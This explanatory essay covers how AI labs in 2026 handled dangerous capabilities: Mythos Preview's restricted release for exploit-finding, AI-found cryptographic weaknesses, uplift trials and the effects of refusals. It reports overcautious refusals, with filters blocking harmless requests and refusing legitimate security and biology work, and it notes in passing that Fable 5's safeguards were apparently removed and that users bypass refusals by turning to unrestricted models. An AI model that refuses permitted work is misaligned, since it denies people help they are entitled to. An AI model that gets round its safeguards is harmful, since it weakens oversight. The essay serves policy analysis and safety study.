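Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead it started a defensive programme, described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026), that gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

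Anthropic withheld the model but published a great deal about it, including a 244-page description of its abilities and safety tests. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe giving the model flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. It produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model had produced two in several hundred attempts. They also report that Anthropic employees with no security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and had one by morning.

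Carlini and colleagues could describe few of the flaws, because over 99% were still unfixed. For some of the others, they published a hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. Nobody can work out the document from its hash, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Carlini and colleagues promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. A hash can prove that Anthropic had a particular document in April, but not that the flaw it describes is serious.

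Outsiders therefore had to rely partly on other evidence to judge the model. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means turning it into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests that mostly measure exploitation. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they looked at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

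The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations were spending far more on searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability, and the lead developer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

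This distinction matters for judging the restriction because the model's skill at exploitation was one of Anthropic's main reasons for the limited release, according to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. Epoch AI found strong evidence of this skill. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute also found a "step up" over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many steps. However, as Quinn reported for the technology site Digit, the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

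### Did defenders use the time?

Large companies with their own engineers used early access to find security flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. The partners together had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, though the update doesn't give the number fixed.

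Volunteers who maintain open-source software struggled to keep up with reports of flaws, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic had used the model to scan over 1,000 of their projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 that the model had rated as serious, and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75.

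Progress was still slow at the end of the summer. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger when the project was almost five months old. The list of suspected flaws had grown to 26,153, and maintainers had received about 10% of them. The ledger listed 202 fixes, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Even the higher number is under 2% of the total, although many of the suspected flaws may turn out to be harmless. Of the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but these figures come from Anthropic's records.

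The delays also wasted some of Anthropic's effort in checking flaws, because developers had already patched 18 of those in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. The longer a flaw waits for review, the greater the risk that criminals find it too. More reviewers and more paid maintainers would probably have made better use of the head start than restricting access for longer.

The restriction on the general public lasted nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Fortune, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that requests about cybersecurity and biology went to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Selected users could get the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. Eighteen days before the release, Anthropic had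 written that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Sending all requests on a subject to a weaker model is a cautious safeguard, but it works only if users can't get round it.

The US government soon ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, and on 12 June Anthropic withdrew both from everyone because it could not easily tell who was foreign (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*, 2026). According to Anthropic, officials believed that someone had found a way to remove Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could withdraw the models because customers used them through its own and its partners' computers. OpenAI could not withdraw GPT-2 once it had published the model's weights.

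### OpenAI limits part of Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity risk. It planned to release the model widely but limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. Anthropic had initially withheld all of Mythos Preview, including its ordinary uses in writing and programming. OpenAI's approach, which resembled the later split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, kept more of the model's benefits available than withholding it entirely would have. However, OpenAI warned that the safeguards might slow or stop harmless work by legitimate users.

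If Astra had caught up with the April version of Mythos Preview by then, Anthropic's lead lasted about five months at most. A "critical" rating doesn't prove that Astra had caught up, because it means that a model crossed OpenAI's own threshold, not that it matched another model. But the timing fits Anthropic's prediction in May that several companies would soon have similar models.

The announcement about Astra probably did little to spur either rivals or attackers. Anthropic already had a comparable model, and anyone who followed the news had known since April that AI could write attacks. How long the restriction keeps these abilities from criminals depends mostly on other developers, because a single unrestricted release would end the delay. Competition also makes restrictions harder to keep. While OpenAI was announcing its limits, Anthropic was loosening its own after customers complained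 about refusals. It promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity. In October it reorganised access for security professionals into three tiers, with more freedom for those who pass stricter checks.

### Could Anthropic have kept Mythos secret?

A company can't easily hide a model that it wants dozens of others to use. *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos* (2026), from the minor technology site VibeCodeHQ, reports that leaked material had hinted at Mythos about two weeks before the announcement. With more than 50 organisations involved, Anthropic could realistically either announce the model itself or let reporters piece the story together. A single finding is much easier to keep quiet, because only a few people need to know about it.

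Secrecy would also have done little to slow rivals. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not train the model specifically to attack software, and that its ability to do so came from general improvements in programming and reasoning. Every leading laboratory was already working on those. Concealing a new method of attack could slow rivals more, because it may be the one idea they lack.

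The publicity may have mattered more to attackers, who learned that AI had become good at exploiting flaws as well as finding them. By June, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) was reporting how fast the model could exploit newly disclosed flaws. Most attackers who read the news could not use Mythos Preview, however, and it is hard to tell whether the news led any of them to try other models, since they had good reasons to try AI anyway.

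### Warning or marketing?

Critics have accused both companies of advertising their products by calling them dangerous. OpenAI gave journalists early access to the full GPT-2 under an embargo, but a language researcher quoted by The Next Web knew of no researchers who had seen it. *The Guardian* told readers to "brace for the robot apocalypse", in a headline reproduced by Zeus News. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) collects complaints from academics, including that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it only to attract the press. Oren Etzioni, head of the institute behind Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". People who worked on AI policy mostly approved, according to CSET, because they wanted researchers to start discussing what not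 to publish.

The dispute over Mythos Preview went much the same way. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that the model was better than others at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic asked people to trust figures it would not explain. An expert quoted by Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, thought the company was "planting seeds in the hype garden" by praising a model that outsiders could not test. Anthropic also had money at stake, since its partners would have to pay for the model once their credits ran out, and by September Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

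Others thought the warning had worked. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos #3* that important people who had refused to believe earlier warnings were now convinced, and that the major companies were cooperating. On 22 June, intelligence agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand told company boards to prepare for AI-enabled attacks within months. They named no company, so Anthropic's announcement may not have been the reason. The rise in recorded flaws that spring is more direct evidence that Glasswing's partners responded. Epoch AI counted flaws only at organisations that had used the model, so its figures can't show whether anyone else did.

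Both readings can be right, because a company can profit from a true warning. Judging the evidence for a warning is fairer than guessing at motives. Clark himself criticised the GPT-2 announcement because OpenAI had made strong claims about misuse without running enough experiments to support them. Anthropic supported its claims much better in 2026. It published test results, used hashes to commit itself to specific flaws, and let a government institute examine the model. The evidence supports its claim about exploitation well but its claim about finding flaws only partly, so Schneier has a point about the second, even if he is too dismissive of the programme as a whole.

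## The cryptographic weaknesses that AI labs withheld in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, which had already found flaws in software, had also found weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography. Programmers could repair the software flaws, but nobody can patch the mathematical weaknesses, so users have to replace the whole method, which can take years. Anthropic published this first result in full because nobody yet relied on the affected method. By December Anthropic and OpenAI had also found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, and they released almost no details.

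### The HAWK attack

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message or a website is genuine. The team that developed it included researchers at Leiden University and a Dutch research institute, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). They designed it to resist quantum computers, which could break most of today's signature schemes if anyone builds a large enough one. HAWK was one of nine candidates left in a contest held by NIST, the US standards agency, and had survived two years of expert review.

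HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make the problem easier, but left open whether an attacker could find one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found such a symmetry in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher supervising it was not an expert on lattices.

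HAWK's designers had proved that anyone who could forge a signature could also solve the puzzle. That proof still holds, as Cryptography Engineering's *Summary of the HAWK attack* explains, but the puzzle turned out to be easier than the designers had estimated. The attack takes about 2³⁸ steps on the smallest version, which exists only as a target for researchers. The best earlier attack took 2⁶⁴, or 67 million times as many. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's code could recover a key for this version in under four hours on a large server. Attacking the two versions meant for real use would still take at least 2¹⁰⁸ steps, far more than anyone can perform.

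Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it, with working code, on 28 July. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the next day, because doubling its key size to restore security would have made it uncompetitive.

Publication was an easy choice in this case because HAWK had no users to endanger and the contest was meant to find weak candidates before anyone adopted them. In the same article, Anthropic raised the harder question of what researchers should do if a model broke a system already in use. It said universities, governments and companies would all have to help answer it.

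### How the rumours started

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the day one of the biggest in the history of mathematics. Cryptography is a branch of mathematics, but in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), Birch noticed that OpenAI's list included none of it. On 28 November, in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (2026), Cook noticed that cryptography was also missing from recent AI-assisted proofs in general.

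Flyorov had drawn a similar inference in 1942 from the missing papers on fission, but the labs might have found nothing. Cook gave a reason to think so, arguing that proving a theorem everyone already believes doesn't break any codes, while an attack needs a new idea. By late November this argument was not very reassuring, because AI had also invented new algorithms, including a faster way to multiply matrices.

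On 25 November, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that the labs were holding back at least one big result about breaking cryptography, though he was much less sure what it was. Two days later, in *Every call*, a comic dialogue with a financial journalist, Aaronson (2026) said he had specific information that the labs would soon release a theoretical breakthrough, which posed no imminent danger. He said he had also heard rumours of worse discoveries, which he could neither confirm nor dismiss.

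Many readers missed the distinction, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the early alarm came from misreading Aaronson. Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, called the rumours irresponsible and pointed out that people still use RSA encryption 32 years after Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could break it. That is a fair answer to worries about quantum computers, but it doesn't address the possibility that AI has found an attack that runs on ordinary computers.

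The launch of a group meant to calm such scares made this one worse. The Cryptography Incident Review Group has 21 members from universities, research institutes and industry, who assess new attacks and advise on how to disclose them. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to its website, which listed a "forthcoming" statement on an unnamed subject. Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that Weis then had to explain that the group was independent of Anthropic and that his post was not a hint. Anthropic did not reply when Otto's publication asked about the rumours. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, found it ironic that people took a sign of good coordination as evidence of a catastrophe.

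### A title guessed from its hash

Anthropic had privately shown its theoretical breakthrough to several cryptographers. One of them, Charles Hoskinson, posted a hash of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Anthropic had likewise posted hashes of its reports of software flaws in April.

But a hash hides only what people can't guess. A title is much easier to guess than a long document because it is a short string of fairly predictable technical terms. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Michael DeBono used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to try plausible titles until one matched the hash. Before Anthropic released the paper, the title had revealed the type of algorithm and the kind of lattice it worked on. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random string to the title before hashing it.

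Aaronson did not understand why Anthropic hadn't published as soon as the rumours began, since the result posed no imminent threat. Waiting gave the review group time to prepare an independent assessment. But Anthropic could have said earlier that the attack needed a quantum computer, which would have addressed many fears without revealing the method.

### Two findings that people confused

The theoretical breakthrough came out on 30 November. Two days later, the US government warned about other discoveries, which nobody has published. Many people confused the breakthrough with those discoveries.

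| | The lattice papers | The unnamed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| When the public learned of them | 30 November | 2 December, with confirmation from the labs on 5 December |
| What they affect | Mathematical problems behind newer, quantum-resistant standards | Some of the cryptography in use today |
| Whether an attack needs a quantum computer | Yes | Not disclosed |
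| Whether the method is public | Yes | No |

Much of the internet's security relies on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, and a large quantum computer could break both. NIST has approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattice problems. Anthropic's papers describe a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems. As the lattices get larger, its running time grows much more slowly than that of earlier methods.

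Aaronson concluded that these problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers. Knodel reports that the review group found the attack would take more computation than known attacks against the two standards. Both findings can be right, because a method that is faster on enormous lattices may be slower on the sizes people use. Aaronson warned that others may well improve the algorithm, but even an improved version would need a quantum computer far more powerful than any that exists.

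In their 2 December warning, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). But in a separate notice that day, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). They are compatible if the danger is serious but still some way off, though neither agency explained it that way.

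On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the warning referred to weaknesses they had found while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithm and refused to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

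Outsiders therefore have little evidence for checking the companies' account. The best support comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. His statement makes it unlikely that the labs invented or badly misunderstood the finding, but leaves open whether the weakness comes close to a real break or only makes an attack easier while still impossible in practice.

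### Guesses and falling prices

Without official details, experts looked for clues. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected several of their guesses:

- Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.
- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged. He inferred that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.
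- Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that someone had broken one such curve, P-256. He added that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than most people do.
- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings and called the matter a strategic priority rather than an emergency.

If Valsorda is right, the government's advice helped reveal the secret. This is hard to avoid, because defenders need to know what to replace, and any list of what to replace also shows what might be weak. But these guesses may be wrong, and even someone who guesses correctly still has most of the mathematical work to do.

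Investors had to guess too. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Bitcoin owners had a particular reason to worry because they authorise payments with signatures based on elliptic curves, and the joint statement did not say whether those were safe. Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 around the time of the statement, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

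These prices measure fear, and perhaps also what traders expected other traders to do, but not anyone's ability to break a code. No public evidence yet shows whether the announcement helped an attacker. Such evidence might take years to appear, since a government that learned to read its rivals' messages would try hard to hide it.

The secrecy failed to keep attention away, but it is unclear whether it caused most of that attention. News that AI had weakened the internet's cryptography would have been a major story even if the labs had published everything. As far as anyone outside the labs knows, the method has stayed secret.

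### The case for withholding

The labs' main argument is that replacing cryptography takes time. It means changing browsers, bank systems, phones and industrial equipment, and American and British authorities aim to finish by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses in some ways data is protected* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. Publishing a practical method of attack now would give attackers years to use it against everyone who had not yet switched.

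Old messages are another reason for secrecy. The NSA says that America's adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and new cryptography protects only messages sent after the switch. If the unnamed weaknesses affect encryption, rather than only signatures, a published attack could expose years of stored messages, and some of that damage would be permanent. Secrecy would then remain useful even after everyone had switched.

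The labs say they also reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the US government closely on "what to disclose and when". Officials, unlike companies, can compare a discovery with classified knowledge of what other countries are doing. But the NSA also breaks codes, so it has offensive as well as defensive reasons to keep a weakness secret.

Knodel argues more generally that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Cryptographers expect their methods to fail eventually and have spent years preparing replacements, so in Knodel's view the panic threatened trust in secure communication more than the discoveries did. The lattice papers are good evidence for waiting, because people who waited a few days got the full result and an expert assessment of it. The argument is harder to apply to the unnamed weaknesses, because the labs haven't promised to publish them.

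### The case against withholding

Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, objects that the secrecy left defenders without the facts they needed. In its statement of 3 December, NIST told organisations to speed up the change and start with their most important systems, but it named no algorithms. NIST also expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards after the research Anthropic had reported, by which it apparently meant the published lattice papers. It didn't address the private discoveries.

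Suppose a hospital uses RSA for its patient records and elliptic curves for its staff logins. If only elliptic curves have a new weakness, the hospital might sensibly replace the cryptography for logins first, even though the records are more sensitive. If the weakness is in RSA, it should start with the records. Without knowing which is weak, the hospital can only rank its systems by importance or try to change everything at once.

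Rushing to upgrade can also cause harm. Soghoian fears an upgrade on the scale of the Year 2000 computer problem, but without the years of planning and testing, and cites a recent failure at the Federal Aviation Administration as an example of the havoc network changes can cause. A rushed upgrade can break an organisation's systems even if nobody would ever have exploited the weakness it was meant to fix.

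The missing details matter less for the long-term plan. Organisations will eventually have to replace both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography with NIST's post-quantum standards, so most would end up doing the same work whatever the labs disclosed. Without the details, however, they would lose the chance to do it in the best order and to decide how much disruption the danger justifies.

Withholding also concentrates knowledge. The Rupture Brief describes the internet's weak points as becoming "the private holding of two AI labs" and the officials they consult. As Soghoian understands it, the outside experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. This makes it hard to publicly challenge the labs' assurances, including the claim that there is no immediate threat. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses and kept them for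 its own use, but offers no evidence that it did.

The most visible harm from withholding the weaknesses was confusion. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, describes an "information vacuum" that filled with talk of banks and large parts of the internet becoming vulnerable within days. By 5 December an unnamed US official was assuring Caputo and colleagues that people didn't need to hoard food. The labs could have prevented some of this confusion by confirming sooner that the new weaknesses had nothing to do with the lattice papers. They waited until three days after the government's warning, although confirming this would have revealed no method and helped attackers very little.

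The arguments for and against naming the affected algorithms are more evenly balanced. Naming them would help defenders set priorities, but it would also confirm where to search. Valsorda and Schneier had already pointed to 256-bit elliptic curves, so official confirmation would reveal less than it would have in November. A rival lab would still learn that the search was worth funding. Outsiders can't judge the balance well without knowing how difficult the attack was to find.

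### What two separate discoveries imply

Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others can find them too. The joint statement doesn't make clear whether they found the same ones. If they did, one lab rediscovered the other's findings quickly, since both made their discoveries "in recent months". If they found different ones, the case is weaker evidence of rediscovery, but today's best models can find more than one weakness in widely used cryptography. The labs are withholding the dates, so outsiders can't calculate how far apart the discoveries were.

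Other work from 2026 supports the same conclusion. A researcher using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also found an attack on HAWK, in a draft dated 17 July, 11 days before Anthropic published. Qtonic Quantum reports that this attack was weaker and used a different mathematical approach. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of the same famous conjecture about the limits of computation. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought their techniques looked similar.

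These coincidences don't give a reliable rate, because people are more likely to notice when two labs solve the same problem than when only one does. OpenAI may also have had its proof ready and released it because Anthropic had just published. Still, the coincidences are a good reason to think that the 2017 estimates for software flaws, roughly 6% to 13% a year, are too low for leading AI models working on well-known mathematical problems.

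If the chance that someone else finds a particular weakness is 50% a year, the cumulative chance is about 33% by the end of June 2027, when the two labs expect to have changed their own systems, and 94% by the start of 2031, the target for everyone else. Even at 12.7% a year, the higher of the 2017 estimates, the chance by 2031 is about 42%. Secrecy could therefore protect organisations that switch quickly, but those that wait until 2031 are relying on nobody else finding the weakness for four years. The labs' silence is most useful alongside strong pressure to switch, which the December warning provided.

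### A pause in cryptography research

Some people suggested in response that American AI companies should stop looking for such weaknesses. The joint statement argued against this, noting that "American labs are not the only research labs." It also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

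Within two days, the leading labs had reportedly paused anyway. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an Axios report of 6 December that the Trump administration had asked them to stop work on breaking encryption, and a Reuters report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had done so. One reason was that intelligence officials feared China could steal the research. The labs' progress had also led the NSA to issue its public warning sooner than the companies expected.

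Theft is a sensible concern because a stolen method would give an attacker everything the labs were withholding. A pause limits how much there is to steal but doesn't protect existing findings. It is also much easier to arrange than the restraint the NSA sought from academic cryptographers in the 1970s, since the government needs only a few companies to agree. But those companies don't control every capable model, so a long pause could leave researchers in other countries ahead.

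The pause also conflicts with the purpose of this research, which was to learn what a model can do before the labs release it. If the labs stop testing and keep releasing stronger models, a customer may be the first to discover that a model can break something important. The labs are responding to this risk by adding safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

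Those safeguards could also hinder defenders. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of the review group, argued that cryptographers must put considerable resources into attacking today's assumptions rather than just hope they will survive AI. That work will be harder for cryptographers outside the labs if the best models refuse to help.

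## When a chatbot refuses: harm prevented and attention drawn

A chatbot that won't help anyone attack encryption hinders cryptographers as well as criminals. Companies accept this drawback because they expect refusals to prevent harm. How much harm a refusal prevents depends on what the person could have done with the answer and whether they can get similar help elsewhere. A refusal could also backfire if it makes people more curious or leads them to use a less restricted model.

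### Measuring what a refusal denies

Researchers define "uplift" as how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other resources available to them. They usually measure it by giving two groups the same task, one with access to the internet and the other with access to both the internet and the model. Anthropic, which has run several such trials, chose the internet for comparison because it is the easiest alternative to reach. If both groups do equally well, refusing to help would not have denied people anything useful.

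What the trial measures depends on whether the model's safeguards are on. If they are off, the difference between the groups is roughly the most help that a perfect refusal could take away. If they are on, the difference is the help people still get. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word alone doesn't specify a study's design or what it measured.

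### Trials with and without a model

In the largest laboratory trial, access to chatbots made little difference to how well novices performed. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts to teach themselves tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

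Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The group with models got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks and did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, though that gap in success could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues estimated that, across all the tasks combined, a model made success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

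So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. Still, it is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching someone. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences, which beginners had no way of recognising as wrong.

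AI helped much more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which means many novices did not use them well.

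Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of their novice participants had little difficulty getting information that could also help an attacker, despite the models' existing safeguards. That figure comes from the participants' own accounts, and they were answering test questions rather than planning an attack.

These two trials used models from about the same period, so the type of task probably explains much of the difference in their results. A refusal that works can deny someone knowledge and planning help, but it matters less when the main obstacle is skill with laboratory equipment. By the same reasoning, refusals should matter more in computer security.

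*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of an unreleased Amazon model that compared four kinds of weapon. In the trial, 527 non-experts wrote plans for attacks, some with the model and some with only a search engine. Experts scored the plans without knowing which involved the model. An improvement counted as uplift only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people who planned with the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan.

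| Type of weapon | Model's instruction rated expert-level or better | Met the test for uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical result shows why the comparison group matters. Experts thought the model taught chemistry well, but people with a search engine wrote plans of similar technical quality. Someone who had looked only at the model's answers would have overestimated what a refusal could prevent. Nobody carried out the plans, though, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would work.

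Amazon then trained the model on examples of the radiological problem and updated the system that screens its conversations. In a second test, the model no longer met the threshold. This result is the most direct evidence from these trials that safeguards can remove uplift, at least for people whose only alternative is a search engine.

### Experts gain more from newer models

Trained people may be better to study than beginners, because they can ask better questions and notice more mistakes. In 2026, Anthropic tested a version of Claude Mythos Preview trained without the usual refusals by asking biologists with PhDs to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Reviewers checked each procedure for 18 errors, any one of which would make it fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for those who used an older model,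 Opus 4.6. Their procedures were also significantly better than those of six people with only the internet, but nobody produced one that would have worked.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports larger benefits. Seven chemists who used the model did significantly better than three who had only the internet, though a comparison group of three is too small to show how much better. In a harmless exercise about protecting rice from a disease, two of three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Every team had the model, so it may have made up for the missing expertise. The teams had 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

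Earlier trials found much less. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an OpenAI test of GPT-4 with 100 people, which found at most a mild improvement that could have been due to chance, and a RAND exercise that found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model. The tasks and participants differed too much to calculate a trend, but the results are a good reason not to rely on reassuring trials of old models, including Hong and colleagues' trial of models from mid-2025.

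### When another model will answer

Comparing a model only with the internet leaves out the other models that people can use. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and the developer can't screen the requests sent to it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that these models largely lack the safeguards that a company can apply while people use its service.

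Suppose that 20 out of 100 would-be attackers would succeed with the best model's help and ten with only the internet. A refusal then prevents ten successes. If a free open-weight model would help 18 of them succeed, the same refusal prevents only two. The real benefit lies somewhere in between, because not everyone will take the trouble to switch. If half of them give up on AI after the refusal and the other half use the open-weight model, the refusal prevents six. (All these numbers are invented.)

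One company's refusal is therefore most useful when its model is far ahead of open-weight models, and less useful as they catch up. Anthropic has a stronger reason to restrict Mythos 5's help with biology than a company with an average model would. An average company's refusals could still stop people who don't know about open-weight models or won't make the effort to set one up.

Some open-weight developers also train their models to refuse. Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. According to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and fails to comply with 18.5% of harmless ones. But people who download Beam can alter their copies, so Reflection AI can't guarantee that the refusals will last.

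Refusals give honest users a reason to switch too. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a study of 40 people who tested computer systems for weaknesses with permission, half of them using an AI model. The researchers chose DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash partly because it would do this work without frequent safety interruptions. Biologists face a similar choice. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it admitted that the model's filters would block some harmless requests and frustrate users. Forkast reported that after an update in August 2026, questions about virology, toxicology and drug design still went to a weaker model. Professionals who switch to a less restricted model for good reasons experience something like the gateway effect, because that model may also answer questions they would never have asked the first one.

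### How users react to a refusal

People dislike refusals, but they dislike some kinds much more than others. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 Americans to rate eight chatbot answers each. Participants imagined having a good or bad reason for each question. For example, they might want classic jokes for a light-hearted book, or want to use them to offend people. They saw a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal:

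- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- an offer of information on a safer topic
- a partial answer, with general information but no details that someone could act on.

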